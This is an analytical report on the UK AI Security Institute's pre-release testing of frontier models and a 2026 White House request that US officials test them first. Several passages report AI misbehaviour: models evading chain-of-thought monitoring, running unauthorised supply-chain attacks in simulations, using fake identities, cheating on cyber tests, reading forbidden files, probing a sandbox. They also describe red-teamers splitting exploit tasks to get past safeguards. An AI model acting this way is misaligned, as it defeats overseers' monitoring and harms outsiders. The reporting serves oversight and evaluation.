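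AISI's other tests concerned monitoring. OpenAI watches for misbehaviour partly by having another model read Astra's chain of thought, which works less well if Astra can solve hard problems without writing anything down. AISI measured this ability with competition mathematics. Without written reasoning, Astra succeeded on half of the problems that take a person about 31 minutes, while GPT-5.6 Sol managed the same rate on problems that take 3.6 minutes. Astra was also much better at controlling what it wrote, following instructions about the form or content of its reasoning in 93% of samples, compared with 48% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

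AISI concluded that Astra had abilities that could help it evade monitoring, but did not test whether it could do so. AISI also warned that the mathematics result might be too high if Astra had seen some of the problems in training. It ran out of time to finish testing how well monitors work when Astra acts as an agent, carrying out long tasks with software tools. That is a serious gap, because the July incident involved this kind of work.

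On 28 September, AISI published a fuller account, *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026), which was less flattering to OpenAI than the system card. AISI reported that Astra carried out unauthorised attacks more often than GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.5. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6 Astra ran supply-chain attacks in 29.2% of UK AISI simulations*, gave a figure well above the 12% in the system card, presumably because AISI used a different set of simulations.

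OpenAI had told the public on release day that Astra was better aligned than GPT-5.6 Sol and better at staying within its authorised scope. Its evidence included a simulation of about 54,000 coding tasks from its own staff, in which Astra was flagged 34 times for serious misbehaviour and GPT-5.6 Sol 73 times. Both findings can be true, because Astra may behave better than its predecessor in everyday programming and worse when it faces a hard cyber challenge with an open internet connection. But OpenAI's system card gave AISI's attack figures only for Astra, so readers could not see the unfavourable comparison until AISI published it. AISI may not have finished that comparison by 3 September.

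### What each side gained

Early access gave AISI more time. AISI shares its findings with AI companies, national security partners and other governments, according to the UK government, so officials can act on a result before the public sees it. There is less public evidence that early access led to early warnings. People outside government learned of AISI's Astra results on the day the model came out, and AISI reported on Mythos 5 weeks after vetted users got it.

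AISI's gain in skill is easier to see. About a month after reporting the July incident, it had tested the next frontier model in a safe simulation of the same situation. It needed OpenAI's cooperation to get those results before the model's release. AISI also learned that its own laboratory was not secure enough for the models it was testing, so it tightened controls on internet access and added live monitoring of tests. Other testers could copy these changes.

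First, the companies gained expertise. OpenAI cited AISI's mathematics result in the system card to support its own concern that Astra was becoming harder to monitor. Anthropic learned from AISI of a serious failure in Mythos 5, which AISI had found after setting the model a challenge and had traced through the transcripts. The gain in credibility is harder to measure, but a developer's assurance that its model is safe is more convincing if a government body has examined the model and can publish its own view.

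Private testers offer part of this too. The security firm Irregular measured Astra's hacking ability for OpenAI and reported that it solved 86 of 226 challenges in finding and exploiting flaws in real software and hardware, while GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34. Four other private organisations tried to break Astra's safeguards. So OpenAI could have launched Astra with a good deal of outside evidence even without AISI. AISI's particular advantages are its links to Britain's security agencies and its public funding.

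### Whether AISI can afford to offend

AISI is publicly funded but still depends on the developers, who supply their models voluntarily, as Country News noted in its report on the July incident. A critic might expect AISI to soften its findings, or keep the worst ones private, to get the next model.

The suspicion has some support. Anthropic withheld Mythos 5.1 from AISI about a month after AISI published its report on Mythos 5. Anthropic gave no reason and did not link the two events, according to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic Withholds Mythos 5.1 From UK Agency* (2026), and the timing alone does not show that it was retaliating. But other testers could easily conclude that it was. AISI also writes about the companies with care. In the *Incident Report* it called for "caution and nuance", pointed out that the public could not buy the models in the form it had tested, and dwelt on its own mistakes.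 All of this was accurate, and a regulator might have written the same, so the tone is poor evidence either way.

AISI's publications count against the suspicion. It named both companies' models within a week of discovering the incident, though it could have described the behaviour without naming anyone. It contradicted the impression OpenAI had given of Astra and declined to endorse Anthropic's explanation for the better behaviour of newer models. In July 2026 it also reported finding models cheating in all of its cyber capability tests.

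Alarming findings can suit a developer. Out-Law reported that some commentators wondered whether the summer's incidents were a stunt to show off how powerful the new models were. A report that a model is very good at hacking may help its maker sell it, so publishing one takes less courage than it seems. This explains the GPT-5.5 result better than the Mythos 5 one, because few customers want a model that deceives strangers on its own initiative. Anthropic also responded by pausing tests and reviewing its security.

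AISI's publications show that it is willing to release damaging results about a company whose next model it wants to test. It published its critical report on Astra on 28 September, after missing early access to Mythos 5.1 and four days after Politico reported the White House request that threatened its remaining access. The publications cannot prove that AISI holds nothing back, because outsiders would not see any findings it withheld.

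## What the White House asked for, and its reasons

The White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic to let the US government test their new models before AISI received them. A senior official said this was because the government wanted to secure American systems first and because the companies are American. No text of the request is public, so its date, scope and duration are unclear.

### The evidence for the request

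Everything the public knows about the request comes from a few unnamed people. Politico's reporters, Sophia Cai and Joseph Bambridge, relied on a person familiar with the matter and the senior official. According to Stan, the White House press office did not reply to Politico or Bloomberg, so the official's explanation is the closest thing to a government statement.

That official is probably the best single source, because he or she defended the request when denying it would have been easy. The British official who confirmed the story to Bloomberg worked for the government that stood to lose from the request, and may have known of it only from one of the companies. Still, officials on both sides of the dispute agreed that Washington had made the request, and neither company denied it. The many other articles published that week mostly repeat Politico and Bloomberg.

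There is therefore good evidence that the White House made a request to both companies about AISI, and that the request put American testing first. The evidence that it came from ONCD in particular is weaker, because only Politico reported this.

### What remains unclear

The date of the request matters most because it affects how to read the other events of September. Koopman (2026), in *White House tells AI giants to hold models back*, wrote that Anthropic appeared to have already followed the request when it withheld Mythos 5.1 from AISI. If so, the White House must have asked before 1 September. But AISI tested GPT-6 Astra that same week, so either OpenAI ignored the request, US officials had already finished with Astra, or the White House approached the two companies at different times. If the request came after Astra's release, Anthropic must have had another reason for withholding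 Mythos 5.1.

It is also unclear which models the White House meant. Kelly tied the request to the three models of 22 September, but those were already on sale when Politico published its story. The official spoke of "every new frontier model", which would cover future models too.

Politico named only OpenAI and Anthropic, but the Straits Times, relaying the Telegraph in October, wrote of developers "such as" those two, so the White House may have approached others. Google is the obvious candidate. In August the administration settled on a security review for closed models, and TechCentral.ie's *Trump admin to review 'closed' AI models before release* (2026) listed Google with OpenAI and Anthropic as the major developers of such models. AISI's list of its own posts also shows research partnerships with Google DeepMind and Microsoft. If the White House was worried about foreign testing in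 general, it had reason to approach Google and Microsoft too, but no report says that it did.

The official also did not say how long AISI would have to wait, and nobody has said that the 30 days in President Trump's June order applied here. It is also unclear what would end the wait. Politico reported that it would last until the US government had tested a model, but the official's stated aim was to make sure that US systems were secure, which could take much longer. The Telegraph instead reported that companies would not share models with AISI before release at all.

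### A request, an order and a legal prohibition

The recipient of a request can refuse it without breaking any rule, although refusing may have unpleasant consequences. An order is an instruction from someone who claims the authority to be obeyed. A president can order a federal agency to act, but a private company generally has to obey only if a law backs the instruction. A legal prohibition makes an act unlawful, usually with penalties.

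In June 2026 the US government issued an export control order that led Anthropic to withdraw its most advanced models, and within about two weeks it also asked OpenAI to limit the release of GPT-5.6, as Gold describes in *White House asks OpenAI to limit its next model release*. OpenAI agreed to limit its model without any legal order.

The September approach appears to have been a request. Politico, Reuters and the Telegraph all used that word or "asked", and no report mentions a statute, a directive or a penalty. The administration had also described its dealings with the companies as voluntary, which implies that OpenAI and Anthropic could have refused. In the June order, it promised not to turn the sharing of models into a "licensing regime", according to *OpenAI Has New AI Models. Here’s Why You Can’t Use Them*. An official quoted in Benzinga's *Trump Administration Seeks Control Over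 Who Gets OpenAI and Anthropic’s Most Powerful* said that decisions on the timing and scope of releases "rest entirely with the companies".

Some outlets used stronger words. *СМИ* (2026), a report by the Russian state news agency RIA Novosti, used "banned" in the headline and "demanded" in the text. Its source was Politico, which had reported a request, so the stronger verbs are not separate evidence of a ban. Butcher wrote in October that the White House was reversing a decision to "block" British officials. "Block" may fairly describe the effect on AISI if the companies complied, but it is misleading about the legal position.

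The request was stronger than a mild preference. The Telegraph reported that companies could share models again "without running afoul" of the administration, which implies that sharing them earlier would have run afoul of it. The White House had considerable power over both companies, and three months earlier they had seen it use an export control against one of them.

### The official case, step by step

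The senior official gave an aim and a reason, not a full argument. Spelled out, the security case seems to be this:

1. New frontier models can expose flaws in American computer systems.
2. If US officials review a model first, the owners of those systems can fix the flaws before others find them.
3. Giving the model to a foreign tester before then adds to the risk.
4. So the US government should receive each new model before AISI does.

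The evidence for the first premise is strong. Anthropic said in its *System Card* (2026) that its September models had the strongest overall cyber capabilities of any it had released. In its *GPT-6 Astra* announcement, OpenAI reported a score of 100% on ExploitBench, a test of exploiting software flaws. Stanciuc (2026), in *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers*, noted that the White House completed its testing framework weeks after rogue AI agents had breached companies. However, the premise applies to British systems as much as American ones. The two countries run much of the same software, so a flaw that AISI finds in British systems may well exist in American ones.

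The second premise is plausible but leaves out a step. A test of a model shows how good it is at finding flaws. To fix the flaws, somebody has to run the model on the affected software, write repairs and persuade the owners to install them. A government can start this work during a review, and Anthropic's decision to give Mythos 5.1 to some US organisations first is consistent with giving defenders a head start. But it is hard to judge whether the official US review includes such repairs. Ruberry (2026), in *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns*, reported growing concern that the administration was keeping its AI security framework from the public.

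Most of the disagreement is about the third premise. A head start works only if attackers don't have the model, and AISI is not an attacker. To justify making AISI wait, US officials need a reason to think that giving it the model would itself be dangerous. AISI might lose control of the model during a test, or somebody might steal its access. It also shares findings with other governments, so a dangerous result could reach more people before the US had fixed anything. These risks are real but probably much smaller than the risk from a commercial release.

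Even if all three premises are true, the conclusion does not quite follow. They support giving the US government early access, but it could have that while AISI tested the same model. The two governments worked side by side on one model from each company in 2024. A defender of the request could fairly answer that those models were much less capable of hacking, so a leak would have mattered less. The defender could also argue that a government should protect its own citizens first and that a short wait does an ally little harm, though that last point depends on the timing.

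The official's other reason, that "they're American companies", concerns who has the first claim on a model, and would apply even to a model with no hacking ability. It would also still apply after the repairs were done, when the security reason no longer did. If nationality was the main reason, Britain could therefore expect to be second in line indefinitely. On 9 September, ITPro reported the Financial Times's finding that British officials already saw a "wider protectionist shift" among US technology companies.

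### AISI's record with dangerous models

AISI had given American officials some cause for concern. In the July incident, models had acted against real outsiders during AISI tests that *UK AI tests found 19 unauthorized agent actions* (Abdullahi, 2026) described as permissive. In April, AISI had published a less serious warning about its own defences. It had put an AI agent in a sandbox, a sealed-off part of its research platform, and tried to hide the agent's location from it. The agent still worked out AISI's name and the identity of one of its staff.

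AISI found both problems itself and published them. *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (AI Security Institute, 2026) called the July episode serious and described extensive work since then on security and monitoring. On 1 October, AISI published an update on its security changes that also covered "the work that remains", so by its own account this work was unfinished when the White House made its request.

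The July incident is a stronger reason to demand better security from AISI than to put American testers first, because American testers and their contractors had similar trouble. ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* (2026) links to ITPro's report that Irregular, a private testing firm, was the source of misconfigurations behind incidents at Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic. If the White House was worried about careless testing, it could have set security standards for outside testers of every nationality. The official did not mention AISI's record in the published quotations.

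If something goes wrong at an American laboratory, US officials can step in quickly and have legal powers over the people involved, whereas in London they would have to ask the British government for help. That supports some caution about foreign testers, but AISI is part of an allied government and had stopped the July runs quickly.

### Models already on sale

The request is also hard to reconcile with what the companies were selling. Anyone could buy Fable 5.1, the safeguarded version of Mythos 5.1, and use it to look for vulnerabilities in source code. Anthropic also built Mythos 5.1's abilities into Claude Security, a product for all its Claude Enterprise customers. A hostile government could presumably get at least some of these abilities through an ordinary-looking account, so keeping the model from AISI seems to protect little.

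One argument for the request is that AISI tests models with their cyber classifiers switched off, so it would have received a considerably more dangerous model than the public did.

The reply justifies some caution about the version without safeguards, but AISI could have tested the safeguarded version before release, and no report mentions an offer to let it do so.

The security reason is harder to defend for the models of 22 September, if Kelly is right that the request covered them. If US officials had finished reviewing them by the time they went on sale, there was no longer a security reason to keep them from AISI. If the review was still going on, ordinary customers had the models before the US government had finished checking them, and delaying the commercial launch would have done far more for American security than delaying British testing. This objection applies to every version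 except the one without safeguards.

### GPT-6 Astra and "every new frontier model"

The official told Politico that "this has been our policy with every new frontier model that comes out". Yet AISI had tested Astra before its public release about three weeks earlier. A Cabinet Office spokesperson spoke openly about the testing on 9 September, telling ITPro that it had happened "only last week".

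The official may have meant only that the US reviews every new model first. If American testers had finished with Astra before AISI started, the British test was consistent with that policy. That order is quite possible, since OpenAI has an agreement with CAISI, but no public source gives the order in which the two governments received the model. Otherwise, either the policy began after Astra, or OpenAI did not follow it and the official exaggerated in saying "every".

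The administration had been moving in this direction since June. Axios described the GPT-5.6 request, which came from ONCD and the White House science office, as the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its launch. Hours after OpenAI announced the limits, Anthropic said the administration had approved a limited release of its strongest cybersecurity model, according to AsiaOne's *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* (2026). *Trump to reject UK plea over Anthropic ban* (Koopman, 2026) reported that White House officials had also signalled there was "zero chance" of exempting Britain from the restrictions on Anthropic's models.

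This was more accurately a practice than a policy. It was about three months old and unpublished, and it may have had an exception for Astra. *As AI models break free, White House works with firms* (Tucker, 2026) reports that lawmakers were still calling the administration's AI strategy "ad-hoc" in August.

### When a delay becomes a loss

A US-first review could delay British testing or remove early access altogether, depending on how long before release the developer submits the model to the US. Suppose the release date is fixed, the US review takes 30 days, and AISI receives the model only when the review ends. If the developer submits the model 40 days before release, AISI has 10 days to test it before release. If the developer submits it 30 days or less before release, AISI gets no early access.

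| Developer gives model to US | US review ends | AISI's time before release |
|---|---|---|
| 1 May | 31 May | 30 days |
| 17 May | 16 June | 14 days |
| 28 May | 27 June | 3 days |
| 31 May | 30 June | None |
| 10 June | 10 July | None; model arrives 10 days after release |

Suppose also that AISI needs 14 days for its tests. If the developer submits the model by 17 May, 44 days before release, AISI starts later than it would like but can still run all its tests. If the developer submits it after that date, AISI has to drop some tests. If the developer submits it on or after 31 May, AISI gets no early access, although the White House has asked only for a delay.

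The time AISI would have with a model before release depends heavily on the details of the arrangement. If both governments started on 31 May, each would have 30 days. If the US had a one-week head start, AISI would have 23. If AISI had to wait for the US review and then another 20 days for repairs to American systems, it would have only 10 days, even if the developer submitted the model on 1 May. Under the Telegraph's version of the request, which allowed no sharing before release, AISI would get no early access however soon the developer submitted the model.

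A developer can protect British testing by submitting its model sooner or moving the release date. Both mean holding a finished product for longer, which is a disadvantage for a company racing its competitors. A gradual launch might help a little, since AISI could finish some tests between stages. OpenAI, for example, gave Astra to a limited set of organisations first and to its paying ChatGPT users over the following days.

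## How Anthropic and OpenAI responded

Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 to a set of American organisations on 1 September without giving it to AISI. OpenAI let AISI test GPT-6 Astra the same week, but it is unclear what OpenAI did with its next models after the White House made its request. Neither company gave reporters its reasons in September, so their handling of each model is the best evidence of how they responded.

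### What counts as compliance

A company complies with a request when it does what someone asks because they asked. The request must arrive before the company decides, the company's action must match it, and the company would have to have acted differently if nobody had asked.

If a developer plans to send AISI a model on Friday but cancels after the White House objects on Wednesday, it has complied. If it had already decided on Monday to withhold the model, AISI still doesn't get it, but the White House's objection changed nothing. Outsiders can often see whether a company's action matches a request, but they rarely know when the request arrived or what the company had planned.

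A developer might also hold a model back from a tester both because Washington objects and because it worries about the tester's security. If either reason would have been enough on its own, even the company's executives may struggle to say which one decided the matter.

### Anthropic and Mythos 5.1

In a passage quoted by Stan from *Introducing Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1* (2026), Anthropic described Mythos 5.1 as "only available to a set of U.S. organizations". Anthropic added that it was "coordinating with the U.S. government to expand access" to more domestic and international partners "as quickly as possible".

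That passage is the closest Anthropic came to an explanation, but it concerns who could use the model after launch and doesn't mention AISI or testing. It shows that the US government had some part in deciding when foreigners would get Mythos 5.1, although "coordinating" could mean anything from keeping officials informed to needing their permission.

Access at launch was limited even within the United States. Jones said the life sciences scheme had just enrolled its first participants, and Anthropic wrote in its system card that the cyber scheme did not yet include Mythos 5.1 but would "in the near future".

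The Financial Times reported that AISI had not received the model, reportedly for the first time, and other outlets repeated the story on 9 September. ITPro and Ruberry wrote that Anthropic had "declined" to submit it, while Jones wrote that the company "did not submit" it. "Declined" suggests that AISI asked and Anthropic refused, but neither Jones nor Ruberry describes such an exchange. ITPro, citing the Financial Times, added that Anthropic had given access to similar American organisations.

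Henry de Zoete, AISI's director, acknowledged that the institute lacked access to Anthropic's model, according to Stan, but British officials did not complain about it. De Zoete's acknowledgement is stronger evidence than the press reports, because he would know whether AISI had access. The Cabinet Office told reporters that AISI "continues to collaborate closely with industry partners, including Anthropic". That could be true even if Anthropic had withheld its most capable model, since AISI and Anthropic had other work in progress, including the investigation of the July incident.

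Anthropic declined to comment for Politico's story about the White House request. Jones had contacted the company two weeks earlier and printed no reply.

Some Anthropic staff spoke publicly about safety that week, but the remarks Jones quotes were not about AISI. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at both companies, resigned from Anthropic and wrote that "neither company is acting with responsibility". Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment research, replied that he believed the company was "trying its best" but did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence.

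### The outside testers Anthropic used

Anthropic wrote in the model's system card that it had run most of the tests itself but had also used outside evaluators, whose findings contributed to its launch decision.

METR, an independent evaluator, had access to Mythos 5.1 for ten business days before release to assess whether it could automate AI research, and could read the model's reasoning. Besides its own tests, METR used Anthropic's scores on 212 benchmarks, a questionnaire and an interview with an employee. It concluded that Mythos 5.1 was probably more capable than any public model, but probably could not reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks.

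Three other organisations attacked the safeguards on Fable 5.1:

- Trajectory Labs spent about 74 hours and sent more than 6,500 requests, trying to reproduce exploits for known software flaws. It got no complete exploit from Fable 5.1 alone. In four sessions its testers did end up with one, by splitting the job into harmless-looking pieces and leaving the critical steps to a weaker model.
- 10a Labs ran more than 6,700 prompts and got nothing that an attacker could use as a weapon.
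- Gray Swan's automated attacker asked 200 harmful or dual-use questions and got useful information on two of them.

These results are reassuring about Fable 5.1, the version on general sale, but they provide little evidence of how well Mythos 5.1 can hack with its safeguards off. Anthropic measured that itself. In one of its tests, Mythos 5.1 wrote working exploits for flaws in an older version of the Firefox browser in 245 of 250 attempts, up from 221 for Mythos 5. The cyber chapter of the system card contains no outside measurement of this ability. AISI had measured it for earlier models, and the other testers did not replace that check when AISI was left out.

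Anthropic had reason to value such a check. It acknowledged in the same document that external evaluators, not its internal tests, had caught recent incidents of misbehaviour. One unnamed partner had found Fable 5.1 exploiting a weakness in a test environment to read files it should not have had. It then discovered that Fable 5 had done the same earlier. Anthropic rated this incident low in severity.

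Anthropic names neither AISI nor CAISI in the sections on AI research and cyber testing. The omission alone would prove little, because Anthropic left some partners unnamed and wrote that it needed third-party approval to describe two other observations. With De Zoete's acknowledgement, the case that AISI did not test the model is solid.

### OpenAI's conduct and silence

OpenAI's record in early September was better from Britain's point of view. AISI tested Astra before its release, and IBTimes UK reported on 9 September that companies other than Anthropic were still giving AISI models before launch.

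This doesn't show that OpenAI refused the White House, because US officials may already have finished with Astra or may not yet have made the request.

OpenAI declined to comment to Bloomberg on the request, and neither company answered Kelly of ITPro before publication. Politico reported that Anthropic appeared to have agreed so far, according to Stan. That remark concerned only Anthropic, so there is much less evidence about whether OpenAI agreed.

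OpenAI had been more open in June, when it announced that it was restricting a new model at the Trump administration's request, as AsiaOne reported. The difference is more simply explained by what customers would notice than by greater embarrassment over the September request. In June, customers would have noticed that they could not get the new model, so OpenAI had to tell them something, but they would not notice that AISI had missed a test.

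### Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna

It is unclear whether AISI received any of the three models the companies released on 22 September. Kelly's article, published three days later, is the main source for the view that it did not, but its wording is inconsistent. The headline says the companies "could withhold" new models. The subheading says Anthropic had declined to submit a model for the second time in a month, and the opening sentence says AISI "won't be granted access" to new models from either company.

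Kelly's only evidence for this is Politico's story about the White House request, but a request to withhold a model does not show that the company withheld it. Stan, writing on the same day and also drawing on Politico and Bloomberg, mentions only Mythos 5.1 as a model that Anthropic had held back. The second refusal is possible, but so far it is only inferred from the request.

| Model | Released | Did AISI get it before release? | Evidence |
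|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 1 September | No | Financial Times report; de Zoete's acknowledgement |
| GPT-6 Astra | 3 September | Yes | AISI's results in OpenAI's system card |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 22 September | Unclear | Kelly reports a refusal, citing only the request |
| GPT-6 Sol | 22 September | Unclear | Kelly expects AISI to miss it, citing only the request |
| GPT-6 Luna | 22 September | Unclear | Kelly expects AISI to miss it, citing only the request |

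Even if AISI did not test these three models, the White House may not have been the reason. Developers may not send every model to every outside tester. Astra was still OpenAI's most advanced model, and AISI had already tested it, so OpenAI might reasonably have thought that Sol and Luna needed less outside testing.

That argument is harder to judge for Opus 5.5. If Anthropic had submitted all its earlier frontier models, as the reports of a "first time" imply, leaving out Opus 5.5 would be another departure from its practice. But this depends on whether Anthropic and AISI counted Opus 5.5 as a frontier model when Anthropic already had the more specialised Mythos 5.1.

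### When Anthropic must have decided

Three things could explain why Anthropic withheld Mythos 5.1: the White House request, existing US limits on foreign access, and Anthropic's own choice after AISI's critical report on Mythos 5. More than one could apply, and the dates are relevant to each.

Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 on 1 September. To give AISI the ten business days before launch that METR had, it would have had to hand over the model by 18 August, two weeks after AISI published its report on 4 August and more than five weeks before Politico's story. But AISI may have had only a few days with Astra, so Anthropic could have decided whether to give it early access to Mythos 5.1 as late as the end of August.

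A White House request that arrived in mid-September could therefore explain only why Anthropic did not hand the model over after launch.

### The White House request

Anthropic gave Mythos 5.1 to American organisations but not to AISI, which matched the request, and Politico's reporters thought it had apparently agreed. The senior official described US-first review as an existing policy, which also suggests that the policy predated the news story. An August request would fit with the administration's work that month on a security review for models like Anthropic's.

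However, when Jones described the withholding on 9 September, he mentioned the summer's export controls but no request about AISI. Politico's word "appears" also suggests its reporters inferred Anthropic's agreement from the missing model. If so, the missing model is not independent evidence of that agreement.

If US officials had finished testing Mythos 5.1 by 1 September, Anthropic could have given it to AISI that day without going against the request. Stan still treated the model as withheld more than three weeks later. The request would explain such a delay only if the US tests continued after launch, or if officials also wanted time to secure US systems.

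### Existing US limits on foreign access

The second explanation is that Washington was restricting Mythos models for foreigners in general, including AISI, so no one needed to make a special request about the institute.

The announcement supports this, since Anthropic described a launch limited to US organisations and tied wider access to talks with the US government. On 26 June, two weeks after the export control directive, the Commerce Department had let Anthropic release Mythos 5 to some "trusted partners", according to CNA's *US allows Anthropic to release Mythos to 'trusted partners'* (2026). In July, Constantin reported that the administration was dictating which companies could have new models from both developers. Anthropic would therefore have had good reason to expect similar treatment for a stronger model in September.

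But the June controls were temporary, and by July AISI was running Mythos 5 with its cyber safeguards off. Any limits in force that month did not keep AISI from Anthropic's most dangerous configuration. This explanation works only if the US government had tightened its limits by September or treated Mythos 5.1 differently from Mythos 5. Neither Jones nor Stan cites a new formal order for Mythos 5.1, although officials could have imposed a limit informally.

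Astra is also a problem for this explanation. If Washington was controlling access to both companies' models, it is odd that AISI could test an unreleased OpenAI model with "critical" cyber capability in the same week that it could not test Anthropic's. The June directive applied to Anthropic's models, so the company may have been under closer supervision. It may also have been more cautious after the directive.

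### Anthropic's own choice

AISI had published its embarrassing report on the July incident four weeks before the launch. Mythos 5 had done far worse in it than OpenAI's model, yet OpenAI kept working with AISI while Anthropic withheld its next model. This fits the explanation that Anthropic chose to withhold it, which accounts for the difference between Mythos 5.1 and Astra more easily than the other two explanations.

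Anthropic may have made such a choice because it worried about giving a more capable model to a laboratory whose controls had just failed, rather than in retaliation. On 31 August, the day before the launch, it had announced a pause in some external cyber tests. The system card is consistent with that pause, because METR was studying AI research and the outside cyber testers worked on the safeguarded Fable 5.1. If ITPro is right that similar US organisations had access to Mythos 5.1, Anthropic may still have been stricter with AISI than with American testers.

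The retaliation theory is weaker. In August, Anthropic accepted AISI's account of the facts and called for more partners, including international ones, to get Mythos 5.1 soon. On 23 October it published its own assessment of the July incident alongside AISI's, and called Mythos 5's behaviour "a severe form of dishonesty", according to Bot Mutiny's *Claude Mythos 5 Fake Identities in UK AISI Test* (2026). Anthropic would be unlikely to repeat AISI's criticism so strongly if it wanted to punish AISI for it. But the assessment came after the reported American reversal, so it is better evidence of Anthropic's relationship with AISI in October than of its motives in August.

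A US limit on foreign access is the most likely main explanation, because Anthropic tied wider access to the US government at launch, before the story became controversial. The request about AISI, which was reported later, may have been part of that limit or may have come afterwards and extended it. Concern about AISI's security could also have made Anthropic less willing to ask Washington for an exception. Together, these would explain why AISI could use Mythos 5 in July but not Mythos 5.1 in September, and why it got access to OpenAI's model. This is still a guess, because only Anthropic and US officials witnessed the decision.

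If it is right, "compliance" only partly describes what Anthropic did. The company would have been following a restriction it already knew about, and might have kept the model from AISI even if ONCD had never mentioned Britain.

### What silence can show

A refusal to comment by either company is little evidence of whether it had agreed to the request, refused it or was still in talks, because silence would have been sensible in all three cases. A company that had agreed would not want to tell the British government, with which it had signed a memorandum. One that had refused would not want to embarrass the White House in public. If talks were still going on, any statement could have made them harder.

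Even taken together, the silences are also weaker evidence than they seem, and they do not amount to a confession. Anthropic deliberately declined to comment to Politico, but the lack of a reply to ITPro by its deadline may mean only that the press office was slow or busy.

The companies' silence is slightly more informative about whether the request existed, since a truthful denial would have carried little risk for them and pleased the British government. But the British official's confirmation is much better evidence.

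British officials also had reason to hold back, because a public complaint about Anthropic might have made its next model harder to get. The Cabinet Office's friendly statement therefore does not show that ministers were satisfied. Ruberry reported fears in Britain that only Washington would review frontier models.

Either company could have cleared up much of this by publishing the date of the request and a list of the models it had given AISI. An attacker would have learned nothing from either about how the models work.

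## How Washington could press the two companies

The US government could penalize both companies for refusing, and by September 2026 it had already done so to Anthropic twice. The Pentagon had shut Anthropic out of military systems, and the Commerce Department had used export controls that led the company to withdraw its two best models. OpenAI had faced neither measure, but in June it had let officials vet the first customers for GPT-5.6. No report connects these measures with AISI or describes a threat attached to the September request. Still, both companies knew what had happened to Anthropic when they decided how to respond.

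### What leverage is

Leverage is the ability to make someone worse off for refusing. A government can use legal authority, for example by requiring a licence and prosecuting a company that acts without one. As a customer, it can stop buying. Its officials can also threaten a company informally, warning of trouble if it refuses but citing no law.

A company can challenge a legal measure in court, but it has a weaker case if the government buys elsewhere, and usually none against an informal request. Such a request works only if the company believes officials would act if it refused, so it carries more weight when the government has recently punished somebody.

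### The Pentagon's designation of Anthropic

Anthropic's quarrel with the Pentagon began over contract terms, because the company would not let the military use Claude to run autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance of Americans. In January 2026 Pentagon head Pete Hegseth told his department to put "any lawful use" wording into AI contracts, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). On 24 February he gave Dario Amodei three days to accept such a term, and Anthropic refused two days later.

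The government went further than an ordinary customer, who would have taken its business elsewhere. On 27 February President Trump used social media to tell every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Hegseth directed the Pentagon to label the company a supply chain risk. *Anthropic Designated a “Supply Chain Risk”* (Mortlock, Mosman and Levine, 2026) notes that neither man cited any legal authority. The formal determination followed on 3 March, and on 6 March the Pentagon's chief information officer ordered staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days.

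Hegseth used two laws against Anthropic and also barred military contractors from doing any business with it, according to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). The ban went well beyond a purchasing decision because it affected customers who had no complaint about Claude. Anthropic, which has an interest in a high figure because it is suing, says the designation has cost it billions of dollars in lost business.

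The courts have disagreed about the designation. On 27 August Rita Lin, a federal judge in San Francisco, struck it down under one of the two laws (Weinger, *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist*, 2026). She also blocked the government-wide ban and the order to contractors. She found that officials had acted from "a desire to make a public example out of Anthropic", according to ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026).

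On 25 September an appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold the designation under the other law. The majority accepted that Claude's restrictions could make it unreliable in military operations and rejected the claim of retaliation. The dissenting judge, Karen LeCraft Henderson, did not think the law treated a supplier's open enforcement of its own terms as a supply chain risk.

Anthropic has asked the full court to reconsider. It argues that the ruling puts American companies at risk of punishment for refusing Pentagon demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. The full court will probably take the case, in the view of Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*

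Anthropic therefore launched Mythos 5.1 five days after one court victory and with the other case undecided, which was a poor time to start another fight with the administration. However, the designation was already in force, and nobody has suggested that Anthropic could have it lifted by withholding a model from AISI. The White House may have had more to offer than the Pentagon. Axios reported that the White House was drafting guidance in the spring to let agencies get around the designation and use new Anthropic models, so Anthropic had something to gain from good relations with the White House.

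### What the export control directive required

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June. A source close to the company told Axios that Anthropic had notified the government of the launch several times and heard no objection (*How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable*, 2026). On 11 June Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, told officials that its researchers had found a way round Fable's safeguards. At least five other companies called the administration.

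Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, ONCD head Sean Cairncross and others first spent about 24 hours trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model voluntarily, according to NDTV's *Inside 24-Hour Talks That Led White House To Act*. At 1 pm on Friday 12 June, an official gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down, citing a national security threat but giving no details, an Anthropic source told Axios. Anthropic left the models up.

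The export control directive arrived at 5:21 pm. Its main terms were these:

- Anthropic needed a licence before exporting or transferring either model to any foreign person.
- This applied to foreigners everywhere, including Anthropic's own foreign employees in the United States.
- If it failed to comply, Anthropic faced "prompt criminal and civil penalties", according to Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026).

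Americans could legally have kept using both models. But Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it cut off everyone that evening.

While the directive was in force, Anthropic would have needed a licence to give AISI either model. No report mentions a comparable legal barrier in September. AISI and the US government both helped test Fable 5's safeguards before the June launch, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). No report mentions a US objection to AISI's part in those tests, so if Washington already had a policy of going first, the policy either did not cover tests of safeguards or allowed AISI to work at the same time.

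### Doubts about the legal basis

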